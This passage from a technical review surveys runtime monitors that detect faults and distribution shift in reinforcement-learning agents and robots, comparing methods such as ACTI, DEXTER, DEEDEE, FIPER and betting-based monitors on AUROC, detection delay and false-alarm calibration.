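$$z_t=\frac{|i_t-\mu(t)|}{\sigma(t)}$$

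Here μ(*t*) and σ(*t*) are the average and standard deviation of *i* at step *t* of normal episodes. The final score is the average of the last 20 values of *z*. The idea comes from physics, where researchers compare processes with their time-reversed versions, but Mittag and colleagues do not claim that the score measures a physical quantity such as entropy.

The comparison can miss the weakened brakes. From 20.0 metres per second, the forward network predicts a speed of 19.2, but the actual speed is 19.5. From 19.5, the reverse network infers an earlier speed of 20.3, but the actual speed was 20.0. Both errors are 0.3 metres per second. If both networks have the same normal spread, *i* stays at its normal value, because the fault cancels out along with the difficulty. In a score based on the forward network alone, the error would be six standard deviations.

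In practice the errors seldom cancel so neatly, but the comparison still brought no measurable benefit. Mittag and colleagues tested ACTI-Forward, a version of ACTI that uses only the forward network. They recommend it because its AUROC did not differ significantly from ACTI's and its alarms came about two steps earlier. They suggest that comparing each score with its normal value at the same step may already remove much of the difficulty that the reverse network was meant to cancel.

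That step-by-step comparison raised alarms about 16 steps sooner than a single average for the whole episode. But it depends on episodes following a similar course. A car on an open road can be in a different situation at step 300 of each drive, so its designers would need another way to choose which normal transitions to use for comparison.

### The value of knowing the action

Mittag and colleagues also tested a version of ACTI without the action. This version has to average over all the actions the agent might take in a state. If those actions have different effects, it accepts a wide range of outcomes, which can include abnormal ones, such as the drop of 0.5 metres per second that used to follow lighter braking.

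Including the action raised the average AUROC from 0.949 to 0.958 and shortened the detection delay from 17.5 to 11.1 steps. The gain in AUROC was small because the agents acted almost deterministically, so the state already provided most of the information about the action. Including the action would probably help more for an agent that behaves differently in similar states.

The main comparison covers six simulated environments, with ten separately trained agents in each. The table shows seven of the fifteen detectors. AUROC here compares each abnormal step with the same step of a matching normal run. The times are medians over the six environments.

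| Detector | AUROC | Detection delay (steps) | Fitting time (seconds) | Scoring time per transition (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 11.1 | 7.3 | 1.7 |
| ACTI without the action | 0.949 | 17.5 | 7.3 | 1.7 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 12.5 | 44 | 222 |
| Error of a single dynamics model | 0.911 | 11.8 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 46.4 | 980 | 18,439 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 27.1 | 17.5 | 2.9 |
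| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 53.1 | 0.003 | 0.04 |

ACTI scores transitions about 127 times faster than PEDM. The difference would rarely matter in a car that makes ten decisions a second, because PEDM's 222 microseconds per transition is only about 0.2% of each 100-millisecond step. It matters more on small chips or when engineers check old logs, where a million transitions take ACTI about 2 seconds and PEDM nearly 4 minutes. DEXTER took up to 117 milliseconds per transition in one environment, which is longer than the car's step. These times were measured over whole saved episodes and divided by the number of transitions, so scoring transitions one at a time in live operation would probably take longer.

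The detection delays depend on a threshold at which about 5% of normal steps raise an alarm. If those false alarms occurred independently, the first would come after 20 steps on average, so some of the alarms that followed a fault may have been coincidences. Averaging over 20 steps makes false alarms cluster, which makes such coincidences less likely but doesn't rule them out.

Of the four kinds of fault behind these figures, only a stuck actuator changes what the agent's actions do. The other three corrupt the recorded observations. Mittag and colleagues tested other faults only where they could control the severity reliably. The table shows AUROCs for the two of these that resemble weakened brakes more closely.

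| Fault | Environment | ACTI | ACTI without the action | PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action has a weaker effect | Acrobot (a two-part swinging arm) | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| One action has a weaker effect | Breakout (a simplified video game) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| All changes in state are larger | Lunar Lander | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| All changes in state are larger | Acrobot | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

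The weaker action most closely matches the brake fault. On Acrobot, no detector scored above 0.65, and even here knowing the action made almost no difference.

### An exact record of a computer network

All the monitors above have to measure how close a prediction is to the outcome. When states and actions are discrete, a monitor can check for an exact match instead. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos, 2024) presents such a monitor for an agent that defends a simulated computer network. The state has 52 bits, four for each of 13 machines, and the agent can choose from 145 actions, such as analysing a machine or restoring it to a safe state.

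The model, called a probabilistic neural network, works much like a table of counts. It stores recorded transitions, looks up the current state and action, and returns every next state that followed them, with its frequency. The attacker's moves are hidden, so these frequencies reflect both how the computer network works and how the attacker behaves. The record for each of two attackers holds about a million transitions. Exact matching is practical because only a small share of possible states ever occurs.

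The monitor flags any transition whose probability is at or below a threshold. With a threshold of zero, it flags only transitions that never occurred in the record. In tests of 1,000 normal 100-step episodes against each of two attackers, Meander and B_line, this setting produced alarms in 15 Meander episodes and one B_line episode. Raising the threshold to 0.00001 produced alarms in all 1,000 Meander episodes and 782 B_line episodes.

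This jump makes it unclear which probability the program calculates. Samaddar and colleagues describe the probability of a next state given the current state and action. If the program calculates this, the higher threshold would flag only outcomes that follow a state and action less than once in 100,000 times, and finding one in every episode would be surprising. The results fit better if the program divides each transition's count by the total number of recorded transitions. It would then flag any transition recorded fewer than about ten times, including an ordinary outcome in a rare state. A zero threshold avoids this confusion, but it still can't distinguish an unexpected outcome from a new state or an action never tried in that state.

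When the attacker switched from Meander to B_line during an episode, the monitor raised an alarm at the next step. The machines worked as before, but the defender's actions now appeared to have different effects. The fallback restored the affected machine before the agent switched to the policy for the new attacker. With this restoration, the monitor flagged at most two transitions per episode. Without it, the alarms continued even after the agent had switched policies. The comparison counts flagged transitions, not damage to the network, so it doesn't show how much security the fallback added.

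### Random outcomes and poor predictions

*Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) notes that detecting a change is relatively easy when both the environment and the policy are deterministic. A new outcome is then strong evidence that something has changed. In a random environment, a fault may only make a known outcome more common. For example, if a car's wheels used to slip in 10% of braking steps and now slip in 30%, each slip is still an outcome that appears in the record.

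When an action's effects are random, a monitor can also miss outcomes that never occurred in the record. Suppose full braking slows the car by 0.8 metres per second when the tyres grip, which happens 90% of the time, and by 0.2 when they slip. A single bell curve fitted to these data has an average of 0.74 and a standard deviation of 0.18. A drop of 0.5 is only 1.3 standard deviations from that average, although the car never slowed by that amount in training. A monitor could detect the fault by using a model that represents the two outcomes separately.

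A poor dynamics model can also cause false alarms, especially for actions that are rare in the record, such as emergency braking. The model's predictions for emergency braking may be far off even when the brakes are working properly, so the monitor could hand control to the fallback in the middle of an emergency.

Prediction errors also change while a dynamics model is still learning, so a fixed threshold can cause false alarms. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) compares the error with a slowly moving baseline, so that only an abrupt jump triggers an alarm. However, this method could miss gradual brake wear, because the baseline could adjust to it.

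A monitor can also predict several steps ahead instead of one. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) does this with a model trained on the same data as the policy. Over ten steps of full braking, the weakened brakes would leave the car 3 metres per second faster than predicted, which is easier to detect than the difference of 0.3 after one step. But the model's own errors also build up, and the monitor has to wait for the outcome. The method assumes that wherever the model's error is high, the policy is not confident. Haider and colleagues' cart policy coped with disturbances that PEDM detected easily, so high model error does not always mean that the policy will fail.

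### Alarms that come after the action

Suppose the agent starts full braking 30 metres from the obstacle, at 20 metres per second. Healthy brakes would stop the car in 25 metres, but the weakened ones need 40. Even if the alarm is immediate, after the first step, when the obstacle is still 28 metres away, the car would hit it at about 10 metres per second if the fallback uses the same brakes. The fallback would need another way to prevent the crash, such as steering or a second brake.

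*Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) checks plans before a robot carries them out by comparing the proposed sequences of states and actions with a learned transition model. In a simulated pushing task, the model's error distinguished 700 normal sequences from 5,250 artificially altered ones with an AUROC of 0.982. This check can detect a plan that contradicts the model, but it would miss the weakened brakes because the plan and the model would both be based on working brakes.

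The alarm is more useful if the fault appears during harmless braking, perhaps at a traffic light an hour earlier, but lighter braking gives weaker evidence. If light braking normally slows the car by 0.1 metres per second at each step, the weakened brakes slow it by about 0.06, a difference smaller than the ordinary variation of 0.05. The monitor would need about seven steps of light braking for the average error to reach the 5% significance level. If the car has not braked since the fault began, there is no evidence of the fault, so designers could schedule a short, low-speed brake test before each trip.

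## Judging a sequence of decisions without constant false alarms

A monitor that scores single transitions makes a new judgement at every step, so every step is another chance of a false alarm. With Haider and colleagues' threshold, the 99th percentile of normal scores, about 1% of normal steps raise an alarm. If the steps of a normal 200-step episode were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

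$$1-0.99^{200}\approx 0.87$$

A fallback that took over at every alarm would interrupt 87 of every 100 normal episodes. To interrupt only one in 100, the designers would have to cut false alarms to about one in every 20,000 steps.

### Why steps are not independent

A cart that moves unusually fast at one step still moves fast at the next, so high scores come in clusters. The table compares three monitors that each raise an alarm at 1% of normal steps.

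| How often the score changes | Average alarms per 200-step episode | Episodes with at least one alarm |
|---|---|---|
| At every step, independently | 2 | 87% |
| Once every 10 steps | 2 | 18% |
| Only between episodes | 2 | 1% |

The alarm rate per step determines the average number of alarms, but not how many episodes contain one. Designers can only find that out by counting the episodes that have at least one alarm.

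Waiting for several alarms in a row reduces false alarms only if the scores change quickly. Three alarms in a row would occur in about 0.02% of normal episodes if the scores were independent from step to step, but in 18% if the score changed only once every 10 steps, exactly as often as a single alarm.

### DEXTER: features of the last ten steps

The way consecutive readings depend on each other can also reveal a fault. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a smudge on a robot's camera lens, which causes a series of related errors, whereas ordinary noise pushes readings up and down at random. Each reading may look normal on its own, so a monitor that checks one transition at a time can easily miss the smudge.

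Their monitor, DEXTER, treats each state variable over the last ten states as a separate series and calculates features of that series, such as its maximum, its number of peaks and how closely each value follows the one before. An isolation forest then compares these features with those of windows from normal episodes.

An isolation forest consists of many trees that split the normal data by repeatedly picking a random feature and a random value between that feature's lowest and highest values. Unusual cases end up alone after a few splits. For example, if a feature has the values 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1, 5.2 and 9.0 in six windows, the first split on it separates the 9.0 from all the others 90% of the time. DEXTER gives a live window a high score if it ends up alone after few splits, and averages the scores over all state variables.

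All the splits lie within the recorded range, so a value far outside that range follows the same path as one just outside it. The score therefore stops rising once a fault is large.

### Adding up small deviations

DEXTER's score at a single step may be only slightly raised. The cumulative sum method (CUSUM), which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up such small deviations. Nasvytis and colleagues' version, DEXTER+C, updates a sum *S* at every step:

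$$S_t=\max\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+A_t-\bar A\right)$$

where $A_t$ is DEXTER's score at step *t* and $\bar A$ is its average in normal data. Suppose the average is 0.40 and the monitor raises an alarm when *S* exceeds 0.35.

| Step | Score | Score minus average | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | +0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | +0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.55 | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.45 | +0.05 | 0.30 |
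| 6 | 0.55 | +0.15 | 0.45 (alarm) |

A threshold of 0.60 on single scores would have raised no alarm at any of these steps.

At step 2 the sum would have been −0.05, but the formula resets it to zero. Without this reset, a long quiet period would delay later alarms. If the scores stayed at 0.38 for 100 steps, the sum would fall to −2. A fault that raised the scores to 0.55 would then need 16 steps instead of three to trigger an alarm.

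Nasvytis and colleagues record the highest sum in each normal episode and set the threshold so that only 1% of these maxima exceed it. This controls the false alarm rate per episode. However, their published calibration procedure leaves out the reset to zero, which makes the recorded maxima too low. If their program does the same, the actual false alarm rate would be about 2% for long episodes with independent scores.

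The right threshold also depends on the length of the episodes. In normal operation the sum fluctuates randomly above its floor of zero, and its peak grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so a run ten times longer typically peaks about three times higher. A threshold set using 200-step episodes would therefore cause frequent false alarms on a machine that runs all day. Designers can prevent this by subtracting slightly more than the average at each step, but very small faults would then no longer accumulate in the sum.

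### Tests with correlated noise

Nasvytis and colleagues trained agents in environments with random noise, then made the noise correlated partway through each test episode. In the simplest case, each error depends on the previous one:

$$y_t=\varphi\,y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$$

where ε is fresh random noise. They say that they kept the overall size of the noise constant. This requires a smaller ε, because with φ = 0.95 and an unchanged ε, the errors would become about 3.2 times larger.

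DEXTER was compared with PEDM, which scores the prediction error of single transitions, and with a version of PEDM that adds a cumulative sum. The table shows four of the results. A missed episode counts as its full length, about 200 steps.

| Change during the episode | AUROC, PEDM | AUROC, DEXTER | Steps to alarm, PEDM with sum | Steps to alarm, DEXTER+C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart: correlated noise in the observations, medium | 0.60 | 0.89 | 133 | 13 |
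| Cart: correlated noise in the states, medium | 0.63 | 0.88 | 53 | 18 |
| Cart: actions multiplied by a factor, severe | 0.94 | 0.64 | 1.7 | 50 |
| Robot arm (Reacher): actions multiplied by a factor, severe | 0.95 | 0.69 | 197 | 53 |

DEXTER had a higher AUROC than PEDM in nearly all the tests with correlated noise. PEDM was mostly better at detecting severe changes to the physics, which are visible in a single transition. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

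The last row shows why a high AUROC is not enough. PEDM's scores separated normal from abnormal steps almost perfectly, yet its cumulative version missed nearly every episode, so its threshold must have been far too high. The averages also mix delays with misses. An average of 20 steps could mean that every episode had an alarm after 20 steps, or that 90% of episodes had an immediate alarm and 10% had none.

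The AUROC figures can be higher than usual because Nasvytis and colleagues subtracted the AUROC from 1 whenever abnormal steps scored lower than normal ones, so no detector could get less than 0.5. A cumulative sum that responds only to high scores would miss a fault that lowers the scores.

### DEEDEE: two features instead of 794

DEXTER turns each series of ten numbers into 794 features. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replaced them with two. Their abstract describes these as an average over the episode and a similarity to a summary of the training data. In the procedure itself, both features come from the last *w* = 10 values of one state variable:

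$$\bar x_t=\frac1w\sum_{i=0}^{w-1}x_{t-i},\qquad k_t=s\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{w-1}(x_t-x_{t-i})^2\right)$$

The first feature is the mean of the window. The second, a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, measures how similar the newest value is to the other nine. It equals *s* when all ten values are identical and approaches zero as the values diverge. The training data are used afterwards, when isolation forests compare the two features with those of normal windows, as in DEXTER.

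The designers have to choose σ, which determines how quickly the similarity falls. Aljaafari and colleagues tuned it on 100 separate episodes. They also list *s* as a setting and use 1.5, but its value makes no difference because multiplying a feature by a constant stretches its range and all the random splits by the same amount.

Neither feature measures correlation directly, and Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why the features detect correlated noise. A short calculation suggests a reason. The average of ten independent errors with standard deviation 1 has a standard deviation of 0.32. For correlated errors of the same overall size with φ = 0.95, that figure is 0.92, so the window's mean varies much more. The expected sum of squared differences in the second formula falls from 18 to about 4, so the similarity rises.

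The next table shows the published AUROCs for each kind of change, averaged over two tasks. The tasks were the cart and Reacher for both kinds of correlated noise, and Pusher and Reacher for the changes to the physics.

| Change | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated noise in the observations | 0.622 | 0.806 | 0.855 |
| Correlated noise in the states | 0.569 | 0.697 | 0.791 |
| Changes to the physics or the actions | 0.755 | 0.789 | 0.761 |

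The claimed accuracy gain of about 5% is the difference in AUROC, in percentage points, between DEEDEE and DEXTER in the first row. The gain is larger in the second row, but in the third DEEDEE does slightly worse than DEXTER. With correlated noise in the observations, the similarity alone averaged 0.816 and the mean alone averaged 0.778, so a single feature can roughly match DEXTER's 0.794.

The claim that DEEDEE needs about 600 times less computing matches the training times. On 45 episodes of 100 steps, DEEDEE trained in about 2 seconds and DEXTER in 20 minutes. PEDM took 4 minutes, about 110 times as long as DEEDEE. Aljaafari and colleagues do not report the time per decision, though calculating two features should take far less time than calculating 794.

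Some of the results in the third row may have nothing to do with the faults. On Pusher, DEEDEE scored between 0.83 and 0.85 for almost every fault, minor or severe, though one would expect severe faults to be easier to detect. In these tests the normal steps come before the fault and the abnormal ones after it, so any score that rises or falls steadily during an episode will separate them. If the fault is equally likely to start at any step, using the step number as the score would give an AUROC of 0.83. Mittag and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each abnormal step with the same step of a normal run.

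Aljaafari and colleagues also announce a cumulative version, DEEDEE+C, but don't describe or test it. Their results therefore don't show how many normal episodes DEEDEE would interrupt.

### Calibrating on whole normal runs

Designers can control false alarms over an episode by treating each recorded run as one case. They take the highest score in each normal run and set the threshold from these maxima. The conformal threshold in MDX works the same way, except that it ranks single states.

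With *M* normal runs and a target false alarm rate of δ, the threshold is the maximum with rank

$$\left\lceil (M+1)(1-\delta)\right\rceil$$

counted from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and a target of 5%, this is the 95th smallest maximum.

If the 99 recorded runs and a new normal run all come from the same conditions, the new run's maximum is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the five highest, which has a probability of 5%. The dependence between steps doesn't matter, because each run contributes only one number.

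However, the runs must be interchangeable. Ninety-nine runs from one afternoon, all with the same box, provide little information about runs with a different box the next morning. The 5% false-alarm rate is also an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the designers might have recorded. For any particular set, the true rate typically lies between 3% and 7%.

A false-alarm target of 5% requires at least 19 runs, and a target of 1% requires at least 99. With only ten runs, the highest possible threshold is the largest of the ten maxima, and a new normal run exceeds it with a probability of one in 11, or about 9%.

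### FIPER: two scores for robots that learn by imitation

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* applies this calibration to robots that learn from human demonstrations instead of rewards. Its monitor, FIPER, needs no recorded failures and raises an alarm only when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its policy's choice of action is also uncertain.

FIPER uses two networks to score how unfamiliar an observation is. Both receive the policy's features. One has fixed random weights, and FIPER trains the other to match its output on observations from successful runs. The score is the size of the difference between the two outputs, which is usually larger for unfamiliar observations.

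These policies choose partly at random, so FIPER measures indecision by comparing several plans for the same observation. In the block tasks, the policy generates 32 plans, each with the next eight actions. FIPER sorts the planned positions at each future step into small boxes in space and calculates the entropy of their distribution across the boxes. If half of the plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, and each group fits in one box, the entropy is 1 bit. If all 32 end up in different boxes, it is 5 bits. The variance would be high in both cases, even though the robot has two good options in the first.

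FIPER adds up each of its two scores over a sliding window of recent decisions and compares each sum with its own threshold. It raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds at the same time. If each score alone has a false alarm rate of at most 5% per run, the combined rule also has a rate of at most 5%. If either score could trigger the alarm by itself, the limit would be 10%.

The researchers tested FIPER on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair). They tried three kinds of threshold:

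- The **constant threshold** comes from the highest score in each run, as in the example with 99 runs.
- The **band** follows the average score at each moment of a run and adds a margin. The researchers set the margin from each run's largest deviation from that average, so it still covers the whole run.
- The **separate thresholds** come from the normal scores at each moment alone. They ignore the fact that a run has many chances to exceed them, so they have no guarantee for the whole run.

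The results are averages over the five tasks and over false alarm targets from 1% to 10%.

| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Constant | 59% | 13% |
| Both scores are high | Band | 72% | 16% |
| Both scores are high | Separate | 91% | 35% |
| Either score is high | Constant | 93% | 57% |

The researchers chose the third version for their main results because it had the best combination of accuracy and early warning. Its alarms came after 30% of the maximum run length on average, compared with 45% for the constant threshold. This version catches 91% of failures, but it does not have the guarantee and would interrupt about a third of successful runs.

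Even the constant threshold's 13% is above the highest target. The guarantee covers only successful runs in the original conditions, and most test runs took place in altered ones, with different block sizes for instance, so this result does not contradict it. The two real tasks had only ten calibration runs each, enough for a target of 10% but not for the lower ones. The researchers also calibrated the thresholds on the runs they had used to train the unfamiliarity score, and they acknowledge that a strict guarantee would need separate runs. Scores tend to be lower on data that a network has trained on, which makes the threshold too low.

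The length of the window also matters. When the researchers used only the current decision's score, most successful runs triggered an alarm. When they added up all scores since the start of the run, alarms came much later. Failed runs usually last longer, so their totals end up higher, but by then it is too late to help.

### Evidence from one episode to the next

Designers can also control false alarms with a number that behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Its successive values form a martingale, meaning that the expected next value equals the present one, whatever has happened so far. If the number starts at 1 and can't become negative, the probability that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. If the probability were higher, a gambler who stopped on reaching 100 would have more than 1 on average, and the game would not be fair. A monitor that raises an alarm at 100 therefore has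 at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one.

Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, built such a monitor for robots that repeat a task. After each episode, the program takes one new image and one older image that it had set aside. A small network then predicts which is the newer of the two. If nothing has changed, the prediction is correct half the time, no matter how good the network is. After *n* episodes with $S_n$ correct predictions, the value is

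$$M_n=\frac{e^{S_n}}{\left(\frac{1+e}{2}\right)^n}$$

Each correct prediction multiplies *M* by about 1.46, and each wrong one by about 0.54. These factors average to 1, so the expected value of *M* stays constant as long as conditions don't change. The network keeps training after each episode, so it can learn to recognise new kinds of change without affecting the 1% limit.

Even if every prediction is correct, *M* needs 13 episodes to pass 100. In one test, a simulated aircraft trained on morning and afternoon images used a camera to steer along a runway. When evening came, Luo and colleagues' monitor raised an alarm after 14.45 episodes on average, close to that minimum. An existing martingale method took 161.18 episodes and missed the change in 34 of 100 trials. An improved version of that method took 37.44 episodes. In 300 trials without any change, Luo and colleagues' monitor raised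 two false alarms, in line with the limit.

In another test, a physical robot practised docking with a printed target. White strips covered a little more of the target after each episode. The alarm came at episode 21, and the robot first failed at episode 30. This was a single sequence, so it shows that an early warning is possible but not how reliable it is.

The monitor can miss small changes, because *M* grows in the long run only if more than about 62% of the predictions are correct. A change that the network recognises 60% of the time would probably never trigger an alarm. Luo and colleagues could have used smaller multipliers to make the monitor more sensitive to such changes, but it would then take longer to detect large ones.

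The guarantee assumes that normal episodes could have occurred in any order. A delivery robot that works mornings in summer and evenings in winter would violate this assumption even if it had trained on both, and the network could learn to distinguish recent evenings from older mornings. The monitor uses only one result per episode, and Luo and colleagues state that it is not meant to stop a robot mid-episode, for example after a sudden fault. It is better suited to alerting engineers that a fleet needs new training data.

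### Betting against a model at every step

A monitor can use the same principle within a run if it has a model of the environment. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) studies models that, like those of Skurka and colleagues, give a range for the probability of each next state, because any single estimate from limited data is almost certainly slightly wrong.

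At each step, the monitor bets all of its imaginary wealth on the next state. A bet is a list of multipliers, one for each possible next state. It is fair if the average multiplier is at most 1 under every probability the model allows. The wealth starts at 1, and the monitor raises an alarm when it reaches 1/α. The chance of a false alarm is then at most α over a run of any length. This property, known as anytime validity, lets the monitor check for an alarm after every step without correcting for the number of checks.

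Kurečka and colleagues use an agent on a line of cells as their example. According to the model, a move to the right succeeds with a probability between 65% and 85%, and otherwise the agent slips to the left. In reality, a wind blows to the right and raises the success rate to 95%. The monitor bets with a multiplier of 1.1 for success and 0.4 for a slip. The highest average that the model allows is

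$$0.85\times1.1+0.15\times0.4=0.995$$

so the bet is fair. With the wind, the logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.045 per step. If the agent always moves right, the wealth reaches 20, the alarm level for a 5% limit, after about 67 steps. For a 1% limit it would take about 103.

Averages can be misleading when choosing a bet. Multiplying the wealth by 1.18 after a success and by 0 after a slip is also a fair bet, and with the wind it increases the wealth by 12% per step on average. But the first slip reduces the wealth to zero, after which the monitor can never raise an alarm.

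A wind that starts later takes longer to detect, because the monitor loses wealth while conditions are normal. Suppose the true success rate is 75% for the first 100 steps. With the same bet, the wealth falls to less than a millionth of its starting value, and the alarm comes about 420 steps after the wind begins, instead of 67. The reset to zero in CUSUM prevents this delay, but a monitor with resets will eventually raise a false alarm. A betting monitor can reduce the delay by learning when to bet. While its observations fit the model, it can keep its wealth constant by using a multiplier of 1 for every outcome.

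The information behind the bets has a large effect on speed. In one version of the example, the agent moves left 90% of the time on a line of 13 cells. A reference monitor that knew the wind in advance took about 130 steps. The learning monitors had to discover it:

| What the monitor learns from | Average steps to alarm |
|---|---|
| The position before and after each move | 350 |
| The predicted probability of each outcome | 1,200 |
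| Each combination of cell and action separately | 2,100 |

The slowest monitor has to estimate the wind separately in every cell, although the wind is the same everywhere. Kurečka and colleagues also prove that, for models of this type, any monitor with a valid false alarm limit can be matched or beaten in speed by one based on betting. The theorem does not identify the right bets, which depend on the unknown fault.

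The limit holds only if normal operation lies within the model's ranges. The monitor may raise an alarm over a small modelling error if the ranges are too narrow, and ranges that are too wide can include real faults. If wind raised the success rate from 75% to 84%, the new rate would still be within the allowed range, so no fair bet could gain from the change on average.

### No limit on missed cases

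A monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies every guarantee in this section. For example, a bet that multiplies the wealth by 1 whatever the outcome is valid, but the wealth never changes. All these methods derive their limits from normal data or a model of normal operation, neither of which shows how large the scores will be after a fault. Luo and colleagues point out that no test can guarantee quick detection of every change, because a change can be arbitrarily small.

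A valid monitor can miss a large fault indefinitely. In the wind example, moves to the right succeed 95% of the time and moves to the left 55%. If the agent moves in both directions equally often, 75% of all moves succeed, as the model predicts. A monitor that checks only how often the more likely outcome occurs therefore finds nothing wrong, however long it runs. A monitor that also accounts for direction can detect the wind.

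## Testing the monitors and measuring the value of their alarms

Real faults are rare, and their exact start is seldom recorded. Researchers therefore test monitors by fault injection, introducing a known fault at a known step. They train an agent, freeze it and record normal runs. They fit the monitor on some of these runs and set its threshold on others. Then they run the agent again, introduce the fault partway through, and compare the monitor's alarms with the step where the fault began.

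### Stored runs and live runs

Mittag and colleagues built *OOD-RL-Bench* to test different monitors in the same way. Their published example uses Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land gently. The agent receives eight numbers (position, velocity, tilt, rotation speed and whether each leg is touching the ground) and at each step fires one of three engines or none. The researchers fitted eight detectors on 30 normal runs of a single trained agent, then tested them on 20 runs for each of nine faults. Runs last up to 500 steps and every fault starts at step 166, which leaves at most 334 steps to detect it.

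The researchers introduced five of the faults by editing stored runs and the other four by disturbing live ones. Editing doesn't work for a fault that changes what the agent's actions do. For example, if they simulated a stuck engine by writing "left engine" into every line of a stored run, the positions and speeds would still be those of a healthy lander. In reality the lander would begin to tilt, the agent would respond, and the lander would soon reach states that it never visits in normal operation. Those states may be much easier to detect than the fault itself.

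Editing is adequate for a fault that affects only the recorded readings. When a real sensor fails, however, the agent usually receives the bad readings too and acts on them. In the edited runs, its actions still come from the correct readings, so the fault doesn't affect the lander's flight. This may make delayed readings harder to detect in the test than in reality. An agent that received readings up to ten steps old would correct its tilt too late, and the lander would probably start to sway, whereas the edited run shows a well-flown descent with readings that are a few steps late.

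### Score drift in undisturbed runs

The tests of DEEDEE compared steps after a fault with steps before it, which inflates the results of any score that drifts during a run. To measure this effect, Mittag and colleagues took undisturbed runs, labelled the steps from 166 onwards as abnormal, and calculated the AUROC, which would be about 0.5 without drift. One detector, based on how quickly similar stretches of behaviour move apart (Lyapunov divergence), reached 0.812. On the real faults, its AUROC calculated in the usual way was 0.901.

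Comparing each abnormal step with the same step of a matching normal run (matched times) lowered the Lyapunov detector's AUROC to 0.539, close to guessing. The AUROC of PEDM, the monitor that measures errors in predicted next states, fell only from 0.935 to 0.874. In live tests, the normal and faulty landers may be in quite different situations by step 300, so a matched comparison includes all the effects the fault has had by then.

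Drift is common. In their later comparison of fifteen detectors, Mittag and colleagues found that eight, including PEDM, separated the falsely labelled steps of undisturbed runs significantly better than chance. Drift can also exaggerate the benefit of a detector design. In a pilot with one agent and no matched times, giving a detector the agent's actions appeared to raise its AUROC by 0.09. With matched times and ten separately trained agents per environment, the gain was 0.010.

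### Which detectors fail on which faults

The next table shows the detector with the highest matched-time AUROC for each Lunar Lander fault. The fifth column is the share of normal steps that would raise an alarm if the threshold were low enough to catch 95% of the abnormal steps. The delay is measured at each detector's own threshold, and a run without any alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps.

| Fault | Run | Best detector | AUROC | False alarms at 95% recall | Delay (steps) |
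|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in all readings | Stored | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Readings drop to zero at random | Stored | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled over time | Stored | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0.0 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Stored | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| Delayed readings | Stored | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
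| Stuck engine command | Live | Kernel density | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| All changes in state enlarged | Live | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Changes enlarged only when the main engine fires | Live | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |
| Enlargement that grows over 200 steps | Live | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |

The time-series detector summarises the last few states using measures such as their average and spread. It was almost perfect on the first three faults but no better than guessing on delayed readings (0.533) and on the main-engine fault (0.489). Detectors that check one state at a time also can't detect delayed readings, because each reading is an ordinary state that arrives late.

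Kernel density estimation scores a state by how few recorded states lie near it. It did best on the stuck engine because the fault soon pushed the lander into unusual states. Mittag and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean the detector can identify an engine fault. Anything else that pushed the lander into the same states would cause the same alarm.

The averages over all nine faults show how narrow some detectors are.

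| Detector | AUROC | False alarms at 95% recall | Delay (steps) | AUROC on undisturbed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 38% | 272 | 0.675 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 38% | 49 | 0.642 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 61% | 163 | 0.376 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64% | 132 | 0.669 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 67% | 130 | 0.457 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74% | 109 | 0.661 |
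| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 74% | 262 | 0.812 |
| Cumulative sum | 0.495 | 81% | 146 | 0.637 |

The Mahalanobis distance reached 0.981 on the sudden shift and 0.889 on the stuck engine, but averaged only about 0.57 on the other seven faults. The cumulative sum is designed to detect small, persistent deviations, but it did not score highest even on the gradual fault, and its overall average was no better than guessing.

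### Delays and thresholds

The delays are hard to interpret without the false alarm rate. A program that ignored the lander and raised alarms at random in 1% of steps would have an average delay of just under 100 steps, shorter than the average for seven of the eight detectors. On delayed readings, the time-series detector raised its first alarm after 73 steps on average. Its AUROC was only 0.533, so most of those alarms were probably coincidences.

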